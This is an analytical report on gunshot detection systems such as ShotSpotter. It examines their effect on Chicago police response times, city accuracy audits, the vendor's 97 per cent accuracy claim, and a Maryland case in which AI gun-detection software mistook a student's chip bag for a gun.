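The drop in arrests is small in absolute terms. An average district had about 64 Priority 1 calls a day, so across 12 districts the drop comes to nearly two arrests a day. From 2019, about 2.2 per cent of alerts led to an arrest, which at 70 alerts a day is between one and two arrests. On these rough figures, the alerts produced about as many arrests as the delays prevented, though possibly for quite different crimes. Topper and Ferrazares found a clear fall in arrests only for calls unrelated to guns, and suggest that alerts may help officers get close to gun crimes. But with their alternative method, they also found a significant fall for gun calls.

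### How a few alerts could delay so many calls

Once all 12 districts had the system, Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day. Each took about 20 minutes after arrival, and records from 2019 to 2023 show an average of 3.35 officers at each one:

70 × 20 minutes × 3.35 officers ≈ 4,690 minutes ≈ 78 officer-hours a day.

Topper and Ferrazares give the figure as 75. If only one officer had gone each time, the total would have been 23 hours.

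Even 78 hours looks too small to cause the delays. It comes to 6.5 hours per district, and an average district had about 1,278 officer-hours a day, so the alerts took up about half of one per cent of police time. But callers depend on whether a car is free when they ring, and many of those officer-hours belong to people who are already busy. A textbook model of a queue shows why this matters. If one car answers calls that arrive at random, jobs take 30 minutes on average, and the car is busy for a share *u* of the time, then

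average wait = 30 × *u* / (1 − *u*) minutes.

| Invented example: time the car is busy without alerts | Average wait | Wait if alerts add 3 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5 min | 9 min |
| 50% | 30 min | 34 min |
| 80% | 120 min | 146 min |

A real district has many cars, and dispatchers send them to urgent calls first, so waits are far shorter than in this example. But the same extra work does much more damage when most cars are already busy.

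The Chicago results follow this pattern. ShotSpotter slowed dispatch by 35 seconds on days when a district had more officers than usual and by 85 seconds on days with fewer. It had almost no effect on arrival times between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when alerts were least common, but delayed arrivals by nearly three minutes between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m.

In districts that already had ShotSpotter, each additional alert in a day was associated with a 6-second increase in the average time to dispatch and an 8-second increase in the time to arrival. At the usual six alerts per district per day, that adds up to about 37 seconds for dispatch and 48 for arrival, which is little more than half of the estimated 64-second delay in dispatch and less than half of the 103-second delay in arrival. Even these figures may be too high, because days with a lot of gunfire probably have more emergencies of other kinds.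 The alerts very likely slowed responses to other calls, but something else that changed in the same districts may have caused part of the estimated delays.

Police support centres could also explain the delays, since they opened on average two to three months before ShotSpotter in the same districts. Adjusting for them made the estimated delays longer. In a stricter test that compared only the districts that eventually got ShotSpotter, the estimates stayed positive but were no longer statistically significant, perhaps because this removed about half of the data. The result therefore depends on the comparison with districts that never got ShotSpotter, which had less gun crime.

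Officers also often didn't record their arrival times. About 44 per cent were missing from the Priority 1 data. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) reports that 49.3 per cent of all dispatched calls from 2017 to 2021 had a recorded arrival. Missing times became slightly more common after ShotSpotter was introduced, especially when few officers were on duty. Topper and Ferrazares suspect that rushed officers skipped the report, in which case the true delay would be longer. Dispatch times are complete, and ShotSpotter delayed dispatch by about the same amount whether or not officers later recorded an arrival. The 23 per cent estimate for dispatch is therefore more reliable than the 13 per cent estimate for arrival.

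Topper and Ferrazares calculate that Chicago would need 36 per cent more officers to offset the delay in arrivals, which is far out of proportion to the time that alerts take. The real figure is probably much lower, because police forces put more officers on duty when they expect trouble, and this makes extra officers look less useful than they are. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (2025) sensibly concludes that departments should hire enough people to answer their calls before considering whether gunshot detection is worth its cost. Lowering the priority of unsupported alerts would be cheaper, but would lose some of the speed that makes them useful.

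### After Chicago switched the system off

Chicago ended its contract in September 2024, which created a second natural experiment. If alerts had been delaying police responses to other calls, those responses should then have become faster, especially in the areas that used to have sensors.

In May 2026 the sociologist Rob Vargas published *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a UChicago Justice Project analysis of the change. It compares response times in police beats, the small patrol areas that make up a district, for Priority 1 calls that were not about gunshots.

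| Fall in average response time | Beats that had ShotSpotter | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the shutdown to six months after | 4.2 min | 2.0 min | 2.2 min |
| January–September 2024 to January–September 2025 | 2.36 min | 1.10 min | 1.26 min |

The 4.2-minute figure that made headlines is the least informative number in the table, because response times also fell by two minutes in beats that never had a sensor. Ralph Clark, SoundThinking's chief executive, makes this point in the company's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*.

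Clark objects that the analysis compares a summer with a winter. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* agrees, and adds that high-crime areas would benefit most from the drop in emergency calls in cold weather. This is a good objection to the first row of the table, but it explains the monthly figures less well than Clark suggests. By SoundThinking's own calculation, beats with ShotSpotter were 1.3 to 1.8 minutes slower than the others from April to June 2024, but no slower in July or August, when summer demand on police should still have been high.

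The second row compares the same months in two years, so the season can't explain the difference between them. Clark predicted that a fair year-on-year comparison would show an effect near zero, but the difference is 1.26 minutes (76 seconds). According to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*, Vargas later told aldermen that responses had become faster by about two and a half minutes, not four.

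Clark's objection to the comparison group is more serious. The city had put sensors where gun violence was worst, and the other beats are mostly in quieter parts of the North and Northwest Sides. Violent crime in the former ShotSpotter beats fell by 11 per cent in 2025 and homicides by 32 per cent. Officers there had fewer serious incidents, so they could have reached other callers sooner even if the sensors had stayed on. The project does not adjust for this decline and gives no margins of error.

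Clark also complains that Vargas left out calls about gunshots. Vargas told WTTW News (*CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*, 2026) that police records did not always separate alerts from 911 calls about gunfire. Leaving out those calls is reasonable when measuring whether other callers got help sooner, but the result cannot show whether the city as a whole was better off, because a shooting that nobody reports has no response time.

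The shutdown analysis would be weak evidence on its own, but its year-on-year difference of 76 seconds is close to the 103 seconds that Topper and Ferrazares estimated when the system was installed. Shutting the system down is the opposite change from installing it, which makes the analysis a useful check on their estimate. Both studies share the weakness of comparing violent districts with calmer ones.

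### What the alerts gained

Police responding to gunfire often arrived faster, and closer to the scene, when there was a ShotSpotter alert. The criminologist Eric Piza led the largest study of the technology, which compared parts of Chicago and Kansas City, Missouri, that had sensors with areas weighted to resemble them. Piza (2024), in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, reports that alerts in Kansas City came 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. That is nearly 12 per cent of the total time taken by the police response, the ambulance response and the drive to hospital. In more than a quarter of cases, the alert and the call gave locations over a block apart.

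In *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) used satellite tracking to measure how long patrol cars took to arrive once they were within 500 metres of their destination. Tracking avoids the problem of officers forgetting to record their arrival.

| Last stretch of the trip, in seconds | After an alert | After a 911 call |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City, shots fired | 267 | 391 |
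| Kansas City, non-fatal shootings | 428 | 383 |
| Kansas City, fatal shootings | 140 | 418 |
| Chicago, shots fired | 139 | 149 |
| Chicago, non-fatal shootings | 85 | 95 |
| Chicago, fatal shootings | 63 | 60 |

In Kansas City, officers answering reports of shots also stopped about 36 metres from the reported spot after an alert, compared with 55 metres after a call. In Chicago, the distances were 26 and 31 metres. The better location probably explains much of the time saved. The gains were much smaller in Chicago, and in two of the six rows the alerts were slower.

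WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024) published figures from Chicago's police that are more favorable to ShotSpotter. Over about six years, officers took an average of 8 minutes 6 seconds to reach an incident with only an alert, 10 minutes 48 seconds with only a 911 call, and 10 minutes 11 seconds with both. If the alert itself saved more than two and a half minutes, adding a 911 call should not have made the response two minutes slower. The incidents that people phone in may happen at busier times, or the clock may have started at different points. The figures also use arrival times, which officers often failed to log.

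The extra speed helped police collect more evidence. In Kansas City, they collected about 30 per cent more ballistic evidence in the area with sensors than in the weighted comparison area, and in Chicago they recovered more guns. But Piza found no increase in the share of shootings that police solved in either city, and no decrease in the number of people shot.

Whether faster arrivals save lives is less certain. SoundThinking cites an estimate from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. Overall, 17 per cent of victims died, but the share was about 4 percentage points lower where ShotSpotter was in use. Across the 2,124 shootings in those districts in 2023, that difference would amount to about 85 lives saved. The Crime Lab researchers put the chance of such a saving at roughly three in four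 and published the estimate in a newspaper opinion piece. The estimate should be taken seriously because saving 85 lives a year would outweigh a great deal of delay, but a one in four chance of being wrong is high for a finding this important.

Most of that benefit would have to come from arriving sooner, or from shootings that nobody phones in. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024) suggests that shootings with a victim rarely go unreported. During a one-year pilot in Durham, North Carolina, the police knew of 52 shootings in which someone was hurt or killed. People called 911 about 50 of them, and ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26. When there was both a call and an alert, the alert usually came first. Supporters often cite an estimate that residents report only about 12 per cent of gunfire, which treats ShotSpotter's detections as the true amount. The estimate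 is too low if some of those detections were fireworks.

### Stops and arrests after an alert

Critics of ShotSpotter argue that alerts send officers into poor and mostly non-white neighbourhoods expecting a gunman. *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stops and arrests in Chicago followed alerts more than they followed 911 calls about shots. It used a Knox test, which counts the pairs of events that happen close together in both place and time and compares that count with the number expected by chance.

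Stops and arrests clustered at similar levels around sensor alerts and calls, and in most comparisons the pattern was the same across racial groups. So officers do not seem to react more harshly to a report because it came from a sensor. This does not reduce the concern about priming, since the officers in Taylor's study made their worst mistakes after what they took for an ordinary dispatch.

The number of reports still matters. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that ShotSpotter doubled the number of gunfire reports that Chicago's police had to rush to. If each alert leads to as many stops as a 911 call, twice as many reports means about twice as many stops in response to gunfire, and all of the extra stops happen in the districts with sensors.

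### Detroit

Davis et al. compared Detroit neighbourhoods that got ShotSpotter in March 2021 with others that got it in October 2022. This is a better comparison than Chicago's, because the police eventually chose both groups for coverage.

Reports of gunfire rose by 322 per cent. Violent crime fell by 6.5 per cent and non-violent crime rose by 8.5 per cent, but chance could explain both changes. Police didn't solve a larger share of cases. Officers' travel times didn't change significantly. This is mostly consistent with the Chicago result, because more than half of the delay in Chicago came while callers waited for a free car, which travel time doesn't include. Other Priority 1 calls in Detroit also fell by 10.4 per cent, which would have freed some officers.

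A second team studied the same early period. Tian An Wong told The Conversation (2026) that the team found no difference in response times. Of 5,853 alerts in the first deployment, two led to an arrest and 798 to the recovery of at least one gun. Wong's co-author Divya Ramjee called the evidence on whether ShotSpotter saves victims' lives "inconclusive at best".

In *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (Detroit Free Press, 2026), Detroit's police chief replied to a working paper on ShotSpotter. The chief pointed out that the paper covered a period before the full rollout, and that officers had since cut the average time from alert to arrival from 8 minutes 8 seconds in 2024 to 6 minutes 49 seconds in 2025. This shows that a department can improve how it handles alerts but, without a comparison group, not what happened to other calls.

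The chief also wrote that 24.5 per cent of Detroit's alerts in 2025 had no matching 911 call. In Chicago, the share was nearly three-quarters. Chicago's alerts might have detected far more gunfire that nobody reported, or far more of them might have been false. Differences in how the two forces match calls to alerts could also explain part of the gap.

### More police trips and fewer calls from residents

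Only one test, in Philadelphia, was partly randomised. Ratcliffe, Lattanzio and colleagues (2018), in *A partially randomized field experiment*, attached 17 acoustic sensors to street cameras and matched those sites with similar ones that had no sensor. The sensors were not ShotSpotter's. Over eight months, police responses to gunfire near the sensors rose by 259 per cent, but incidents for which officers found evidence did not rise significantly. The extra unconfirmed alerts were not necessarily false, but each one took up officers' time.

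Police in St. Louis had a similar increase in work, and residents changed their behaviour. Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn, who evaluated ShotSpotter there in 2021, found that residents' calls about gunfire fell by around 30 per cent while police responses to gunfire rose by 80 per cent. Violent crime did not fall, so it seems more likely that many residents stopped phoning because they assumed the sensors would report gunfire for them than because there was less shooting.

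Results from other cities are mixed. Kansas City's sensor area had 22 per cent fewer calls about shots than its comparison area, but the number of victims again did not fall. In Detroit, calls about shots dropped by 47 per cent at first, then returned to their old level after about a year. In Chicago, they did not change.

Where residents do stop calling 911, some of the alerts that appear to reveal unreported gunfire only replace calls that police used to get for free. The alerts may also be less useful than the calls, because a dispatcher can question a caller. South Side Weekly found in Chicago's police data that officers were far more likely to help a victim, recover a gun or make an arrest when a 911 call accompanied the alert. The call itself may not have made the difference, since people are more likely to phone when they can see that someone is hurt.

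## Audits of what followed gunshot alerts

Cities that buy gunshot detection systems mostly judge them by what officers record after each alert. Chicago's inspector general did this in 2021 by tracing 17 months of alerts through dispatch and police records. The city switched its sensors off in 2024.

### Chicago's alerts, step by step

Chicago's dispatch office gave each alert an event number. Officers reported the outcome under that number and had to write it on a stop report if they stopped anyone. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, used these numbers to link the reported outcomes to the stop reports.

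| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police sent | 50,176 | |
| Outcome recorded | 41,830 | 83.4% of all alerts |
| Gun-related crime report | 4,556 | 9.1% of all alerts, 10.9% of those with an outcome |
| At least one documented stop | 1,056 | 2.1% of all alerts |
| Stop with a pat-down | 825 | 78% of alerts with a stop |
| Stop with a search | 342 | 32% |
| Stop with an arrest | 244 | 23% |
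| Stop with a gun recovered | 152 | 14% |

The stops involved 1,740 people, as many as seven after a single alert. The most common outcome code was "Other Police Service", which officers used for 70 per cent of the alerts with an outcome.

The 10.9 per cent figure is probably fairer than the 9.1 per cent figure. In the dispatch data, 8,379 alerts are marked as duplicates and 8,346 have no recorded outcome. These numbers are close, so officers may have reported one outcome for several alerts about the same gunfire.

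Some of the alerts concerned very serious crimes. The 4,556 gun-related reports include 242 murders and 1,131 aggravated batteries with a handgun, though people may also have phoned in many of these. Officers recovered a gun after about one in seven of the alerts that led to a stop. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how often they find guns when they stop people after a 911 call.

### Unconfirmed alerts and unrecorded stops

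The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights organisation, had published a similar count a few months earlier in a brief supporting a defendant who wanted a court hearing on whether ShotSpotter alerts were reliable. From July 2019 to April 2021, 89 per cent of alerts led police to no gun-related crime and 86 per cent to no crime at all, according to the organisation's *ShotSpotter is a Failure* (2022). In the following year, 90.4 per cent led to no gun-related crime, according to its *Research Findings*. The organisation relied on the same dispatch codes as the inspector general, so its figures do not independently confirm his.

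The organisation called these police trips "unfounded", and SoundThinking hired the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics to reply. In *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021), Edgeworth pointed out that the codes record only what officers find on their first visit. A wounded person may already have left for hospital, or a resident may find a bullet hole the next morning, but nobody goes back to change the code. Edgeworth also found that only 49 per cent of 911 calls reporting that someone had been shot ended in a code for a gun crime, both in districts with ShotSpotter and in districts without it.

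This is a good argument, whoever paid for it. Some simple arithmetic shows how much uncertainty it leaves. If false alerts never end in a gun-crime report, then

precision = share of alerts that end in a gun-crime report / chance that real gunfire leads to one.

In Chicago, 10.9 per cent of alerts led to a report. If 49 per cent of real incidents led to one, then 22 per cent of alerts were correct. But the share of real incidents that led to a report may have been lower, because shots that hit nobody leave less evidence than shots that wound someone. If it was 20 per cent, then 55 per cent of alerts were correct. Chicago's codes therefore don't show whether most alerts were correct.

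An unconfirmed alert may affect people on the street in much the same way whether or not there was gunfire, because officers arrive expecting a gunman and encounter whoever happens to be there.

The count of stops is also too low. The inspector general searched the text of stop reports and found another 1,366 that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match the number of any alert. His staff read a sample of 72 and found that in 13, officers had responded to a specific alert but filed the report under a different number. If the rest were similar, about 250 of the 1,366 stops belong in the table, plus any that officers never documented.

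The gap is larger for arrests. The economists who studied Chicago's response times found that about 2.2 per cent of alerts led to an arrest. At that rate, about 1,100 of these alerts would have led to one, but the inspector general could trace only 244 through stop reports. The matched reports therefore cover only a small part of what police did after alerts, though this doesn't prove that any reports are missing, because police can arrest someone without filing a stop report first.

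### Past alerts as grounds for suspicion

In 10 of the 72 sampled reports, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping someone or for what they did during the stop. They were not responding to any particular alert.

In one case, a man crossing the street raised his middle finger at officers on patrol and shouted obscenities. He had something heavy in the pocket of his hoodie. The officers wrote that they thought it might be a gun because of "many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby. They patted him down and found no weapon. In another, officers who had noted the area's "high volume" of alerts approached a man sitting in a car parked too far from the kerb. They patted him down, partly because the area was known to be violent, and found no weapon on him either. In a third, a man ran from officers and threw a loaded pistol onto a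 roof. This was the only one of the ten stops that the inspector general could link to an arrest.

American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone. The Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that being in a high-crime area is not enough by itself, but that officers may consider it along with other circumstances. An area's history of gunshot alerts may therefore help officers justify a stop, even on a day when the sensors have detected nothing.

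Scaling the ten reports up to all 1,366 suggests about 190 such stops in 17 months, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 320, although the sample was not designed for this kind of estimate. The estimate also leaves out stops where officers had past alerts in mind but didn't write that down. A lawsuit described in *Chicago, Police Officers Used ShotSpotter to Make Illegal Stops, Arrests* alleges that police detained and searched residents simply because of an area's history of alerts.

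The alerts may have changed what officers wrote more than what they did. Chicago put its sensors in the 12 districts with the most homicides, which officers would have considered dangerous anyway. All three of the reports described above also gave other reasons for suspicion. Without ShotSpotter, the officers might have made the same stops and written "high-crime area" instead. But the inspector general saw evidence that the alerts had changed how some officers perceived and treated people. This seems likely, because a long list of alerts sounds more objective than an officer's opinion of a neighbourhood.

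In these stops, officers counted alerts as a reason to suspect a particular person, even though, as SoundThinking (2026) correctly stresses, "ShotSpotter identifies gunfire, not individuals". SoundThinking is also right that police and prosecutors alone decide whom to arrest and charge, but an alert from a system that only reports can still contribute to harm many times, long after police have responded to it. False alerts add to an area's reputation as much as true ones do, unless somebody removes them from the count. Only streets with sensors can build up a history of alerts, so two equally violent streets may end up with very different reputations.

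### Audits in other cities

New York's records separate false alerts from unconfirmed ones, which Chicago's codes do not. The New York City Comptroller, in *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, examined eight months from 2022 and 2023, in which police confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts as shootings. The most detailed figures are for June 2023:

| New York, June 2023 | Alerts | Share |
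|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

The precision of the alerts that month was therefore between 13 and 95 per cent. The New York Police Department (NYPD) objected that the confirmed total includes only what officers establish at the scene, and that later evidence might raise it. The department does not track later evidence, so the size of any increase is unknown.

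The audit also found a clear benefit. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, roughly one a day, but the sensors alerted police to them. But police also spent at least 427 hours, assuming one officer went each time, on alerts that they could not confirm or that proved unfounded. That is about 13 hours for each shooting that nobody reported to 911, though 911 calls would have sent police to some of the same places anyway.

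The June figures are fairly typical. Brooklyn Defenders, a public defender organisation, obtained nine years of NYPD records. Police confirmed gunfire in 16 per cent of the roughly 62,000 alerts they responded to, according to The Record's *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City*. Fewer than 1 per cent of alerts led to a gun or a suspect, according to Gizmodo's *The NYPD's Fancy Gunshot Detector Is Almost Completely Useless*. Neither headline follows from these figures. As SoundThinking replied in *Four Fact-Based Arguments Refuting Bogus and Dishonest Claims About ShotSpotter*, a lack of physical evidence does not mean there was no gunfire.

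*Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) covers the first 18 months of alerts in Fayetteville, North Carolina. According to CityView's *Duke study casts doubt on effectiveness of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville*, at most 24 per cent of alerts without a 911 call could be linked to confirmed gunfire. SoundThinking's *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* counts 752 incidents without a call and describes all of them as gunfire that police would otherwise have missed. Together, these figures suggest evidence of gunfire in up to about 180 of the 752, which is still a substantial number of shootings for police to learn about. The other 570 or so may or may not have been gunfire.

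In June 2023, New York police arrived on average 98 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire, and Fayetteville police were also faster after alerts. Neither audit compared what police found after alerts with what they found after calls, but the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) did. The figures below come from that audit and leave out smaller categories and outcomes that the auditors could not identify.

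| Outcome in Pittsburgh | ShotSpotter alerts | 911 calls about gunfire |
|---|---|---|
| No report needed | 45% | 45% |
| Unfounded | 25% | 24% |
| Report written | 16% | 14% |
| Arrest | under 1% | under 1% |

The City Controller concluded that alerts were as productive as calls, with 63 per cent of alerts and 61 per cent of calls leading to a productive result. Both percentages are inflated, because the auditors counted "no report needed" as productive. But they treated alerts and calls alike, so the comparison still holds, and it is the best evidence here in ShotSpotter's favour. If police also find nothing after most calls, then finding nothing after an alert is only weak evidence of a problem specific to the sensors.

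However, Pittsburgh got many more reports of this quality. Before the sensors' citywide rollout in 2018, residents made around 2,000 calls a year about gunfire. By 2021 the sensors were sending more than 3,000 alerts a year. Residents' calls had fallen to 780 a year by 2024. Confirmed gunshot injuries stayed at about 200 a year throughout.

The highest rate of physical evidence comes from Winston-Salem, North Carolina. Researchers at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville report that Winston-Salem police recovered shell casings after 581 of the nearly 2,000 alerts they responded to. That is about 29 per cent, three times Chicago's rate of gun-crime reports. The gap may reflect record-keeping more than the sensors, since an officer in one city can pick up a casing while an officer in another writes "Other Police Service" for a similar incident.

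### How the vendor arrives at 97 per cent

SoundThinking advertises an accuracy of 97 per cent. It commissioned Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which confirmed a figure of 97.63 per cent for 2022, when the company sent police 270,367 alerts. Only 0.36 per cent were false alerts. The calculation works like this:

1. The company counts the alerts it has sent.
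2. Police departments tell it about possible errors. These may be false alerts, shootings that the sensors missed, shootings that the company classified as something else, or locations that were more than 25 metres out.
3. The company investigates each complaint and decides whether there was an error.
4. Any alert without a confirmed error counts as correct.

The fourth step explains most of the difference from the city audits. New York's police could not tell what had caused 771 of their alerts in June 2023. All 771 would count as correct unless the police reported them as errors and the company agreed. At a false-alert rate of 0.36 per cent, New York would have had about three false alerts that month, but its police classed 47 as unfounded. Either New York's results were far worse than average, or departments don't report most of the false alerts they know about.

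In its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), Edgeworth Analytics checked for underreporting by removing the departments that reported the fewest errors and recalculating the accuracy of the rest. Removing the lowest tenth reduced the 2021 figure only from 97.79 to 97.26 per cent. But this test only compares departments with one another. If nearly all of them leave most errors unreported, removing the lowest tenth will hardly change the result.

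Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) make the same basic criticism, that the figure leaves out errors police don't report. They add that the company has not published rates of false and missed alerts under realistic conditions. The law review article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that the company has largely skipped the validation testing that would support its accuracy claims. One such test would be to fire guns and set off fireworks at known times and places, and count how many of each produced an alert.

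New York's contract measures performance in yet another way:

performance = alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed).

The company's target is a score of 90 per cent, and false alerts raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 105 / 135, or 78 per cent. If it had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, its score would have been 270 / 300, or 90 per cent.

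The formula also counts missed shootings only when police have confirmed them, but counts every alert, confirmed or not. If police confirmed a fifth of those 105 alerts, the top of the range the auditors found, the system reported 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30. That month was Manhattan's worst of the year, and by early 2023 every borough scored above 90 per cent.

Chicago may face the same problem again. WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reports that the city has asked companies to propose a detection system that is 95 per cent accurate. That requirement will mean little unless the city also decides who looks for errors and how to count alerts when police find nothing.

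### The employees who check the recordings

Every alert in these audits had already passed a human check. In the company's early years, local dispatchers and police reviewed possible gunshots. Since 2011, company employees have listened to the recordings, looked at the waveforms, and decided whether to alert the police, aiming to finish the whole process in less than a minute. In New York, they dismiss most of the sounds that reach them. This must spare police many pointless trips, and it is the strongest evidence that the human check does some good.

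The Associated Press obtained a confidential 19-page document on how reviewers should decide whether a sound is gunfire. They consider whether it has the rhythm of gunfire and whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". If the audio is compelling enough, it may override everything else. The company likes to hire former soldiers and police officers, as well as musicians for their trained ears. New reviewers listen to hundreds of gunfire recordings, and some visit rifle ranges.

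In 2021 the company told the Associated Press that reviewers disagreed with the software's classification about 10 per cent of the time. This suggests that reviewers don't simply approve every classification, but not that they are right when they disagree. The figure also combines cases where reviewers dismissed a sound that the software had classified as gunfire with cases where they sent an alert about a sound that it had classified as something else.

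Michael Williams's case shows why it is hard to judge a reviewer's decision to overrule the software. Chicago police charged Williams with murdering a passenger in his car. The software had classified the sound as a firecracker with 98 per cent confidence, and a reviewer quickly changed it to a gunshot. The reviewer may well have been right, since someone did shoot the passenger, though critics cite the change as an example of human error. A correct classification would still leave open whether the sound was evidence of who fired.

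Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice-recognition scientist, told the Associated Press that reviewers under so much time pressure are more likely to make mistakes. In a study he worked on, people identified voices less accurately than software did. Identifying voices is a different task from identifying gunshots, and Morrison did not claim to know whether ShotSpotter's reviewers improve on its software, but he thought the company should test this. The company says its data from millions of incidents show that the reviewers do improve on the software.

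Contracts may also influence reviewers. Under New York's contract, the company could lose two weeks' fees for a borough if it missed too many shootings, but it faced no penalty for false alerts, so sending an alert was the safer choice for the company when a recording was unclear. The confidential document gives reviewers a reason not to send one, since it lists "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind" among the factors to consider, though few people could be that certain in under a minute.

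Reviewers can tell police when they are unsure about an alert. In Pittsburgh, each alert comes with a recording and a label of probable or confirmed gunfire. The label seems informative, because police in Fayetteville found less evidence and fewer victims after "probable gunfire" alerts without a 911 call, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*. The centre suggests that police could give a lower priority to alerts about a single shot when nobody has called 911. Chicago gave every alert the same priority, so officers responded to a doubtful recording as urgently as to a clear one.

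## Case reports of alerts that led to armed stops and arrests

The audits cover what officers recorded after thousands of alerts, but not how a report changed on its way to those officers or why nobody stopped a wrong one. Individual cases can show this, because courts, journalists and official inquiries sometimes reconstruct them minute by minute. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a report can lead to a particular harm, but case reports can't show how often this happens, since false alerts that end without incident rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

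### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating a bag of Doritos. The school's cameras fed video to Gun Detect, software from the company Omnilert that looks for objects resembling guns, and it flagged what Allen was holding. According to the students' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*, Newsweek).

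Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first. A company spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news site, that the staff verified the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and forwarded it within seconds with a short video and the camera's location. The rest of the official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

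| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer arrived, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

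The four students sued in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that police were there by 7:21, that six patrol cars surrounded the students, that many officers had their guns drawn, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026). The first news reports had mentioned only Allen being handcuffed. He told a local TV station that he had wondered whether he was about to die, according to a CNN story in the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025).

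When the search turned up no gun, one officer allegedly said, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". Running probably would have made the stop more dangerous. In Taylor's simulator, a false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man with a phone, even though he stood still until he drew it.

### What each person passed on

Omnilert's reviewers endorsed the software's guess before the alert reached the school. The company's spokesperson said the object still looks like a gun to most people, even to those who know it isn't one. Allen, who was shown the image by police, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy. But three officials recognised the mistake within two minutes, so it can't have been very hard to spot, at least for someone who also had the video.

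Their cancellation should have ended the matter, because under the district's rules the safety office decides whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". The principal saw the alert but not the cancellation.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how this happened, and The Banner reported its findings. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general noted that someone who did this on a phone could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

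The principal looked at the evidence, as designers of these systems hope people will, and so doesn't seem to have followed the machine without thinking. But the principal spent the time studying the picture, when the useful thing to check was whether the alert was still active.

According to the complaint, the principal then sent the school's police officer a screenshot. Omnilert's system showed the alert's current status, but a screenshot can't be updated, so its recipients couldn't see that officials had already ruled out a gun. The school day was over, so the officer passed the report to the local precinct, and it reached the patrol cars as a report of a person with a weapon.

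The police department said that its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be fair to the officers, but it is a weaker defence of the department, because one of the three people who had cancelled the alert worked there. The department therefore had the right information 17 minutes before its first officer arrived.

Some of the officers knew that the report had started with software. According to the complaint that Raw Story describes, one officer admitted to the students after the search that AI had its faults, and another cursed the cameras as stupid. The officers may have learned where the report came from only after they arrived. But if they knew on the way and already thought little of the system, their doubts didn't stop them from drawing their guns. That would fit Johnson and colleagues' finding that people who know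 reports are unreliable still make more mistakes after false ones.

### Fifteen recipients

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Any one recipient can bring the police by passing an alert on, so a cancellation works only if all of them see it. Adding recipients therefore makes a missed gun less likely but a mistaken police response more likely.

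If each of *n* recipients has a chance *p* of missing a cancellation and calling the police, and they act independently, then

chance of a mistaken response = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose that *p* is one in ten thousand, which would be very good for people reading texts on their phones, and that officials cancel 2,000 alerts. About three of those alerts would still bring the police if each went to 15 recipients, and the expected number would drop to 0.6 with three recipients.

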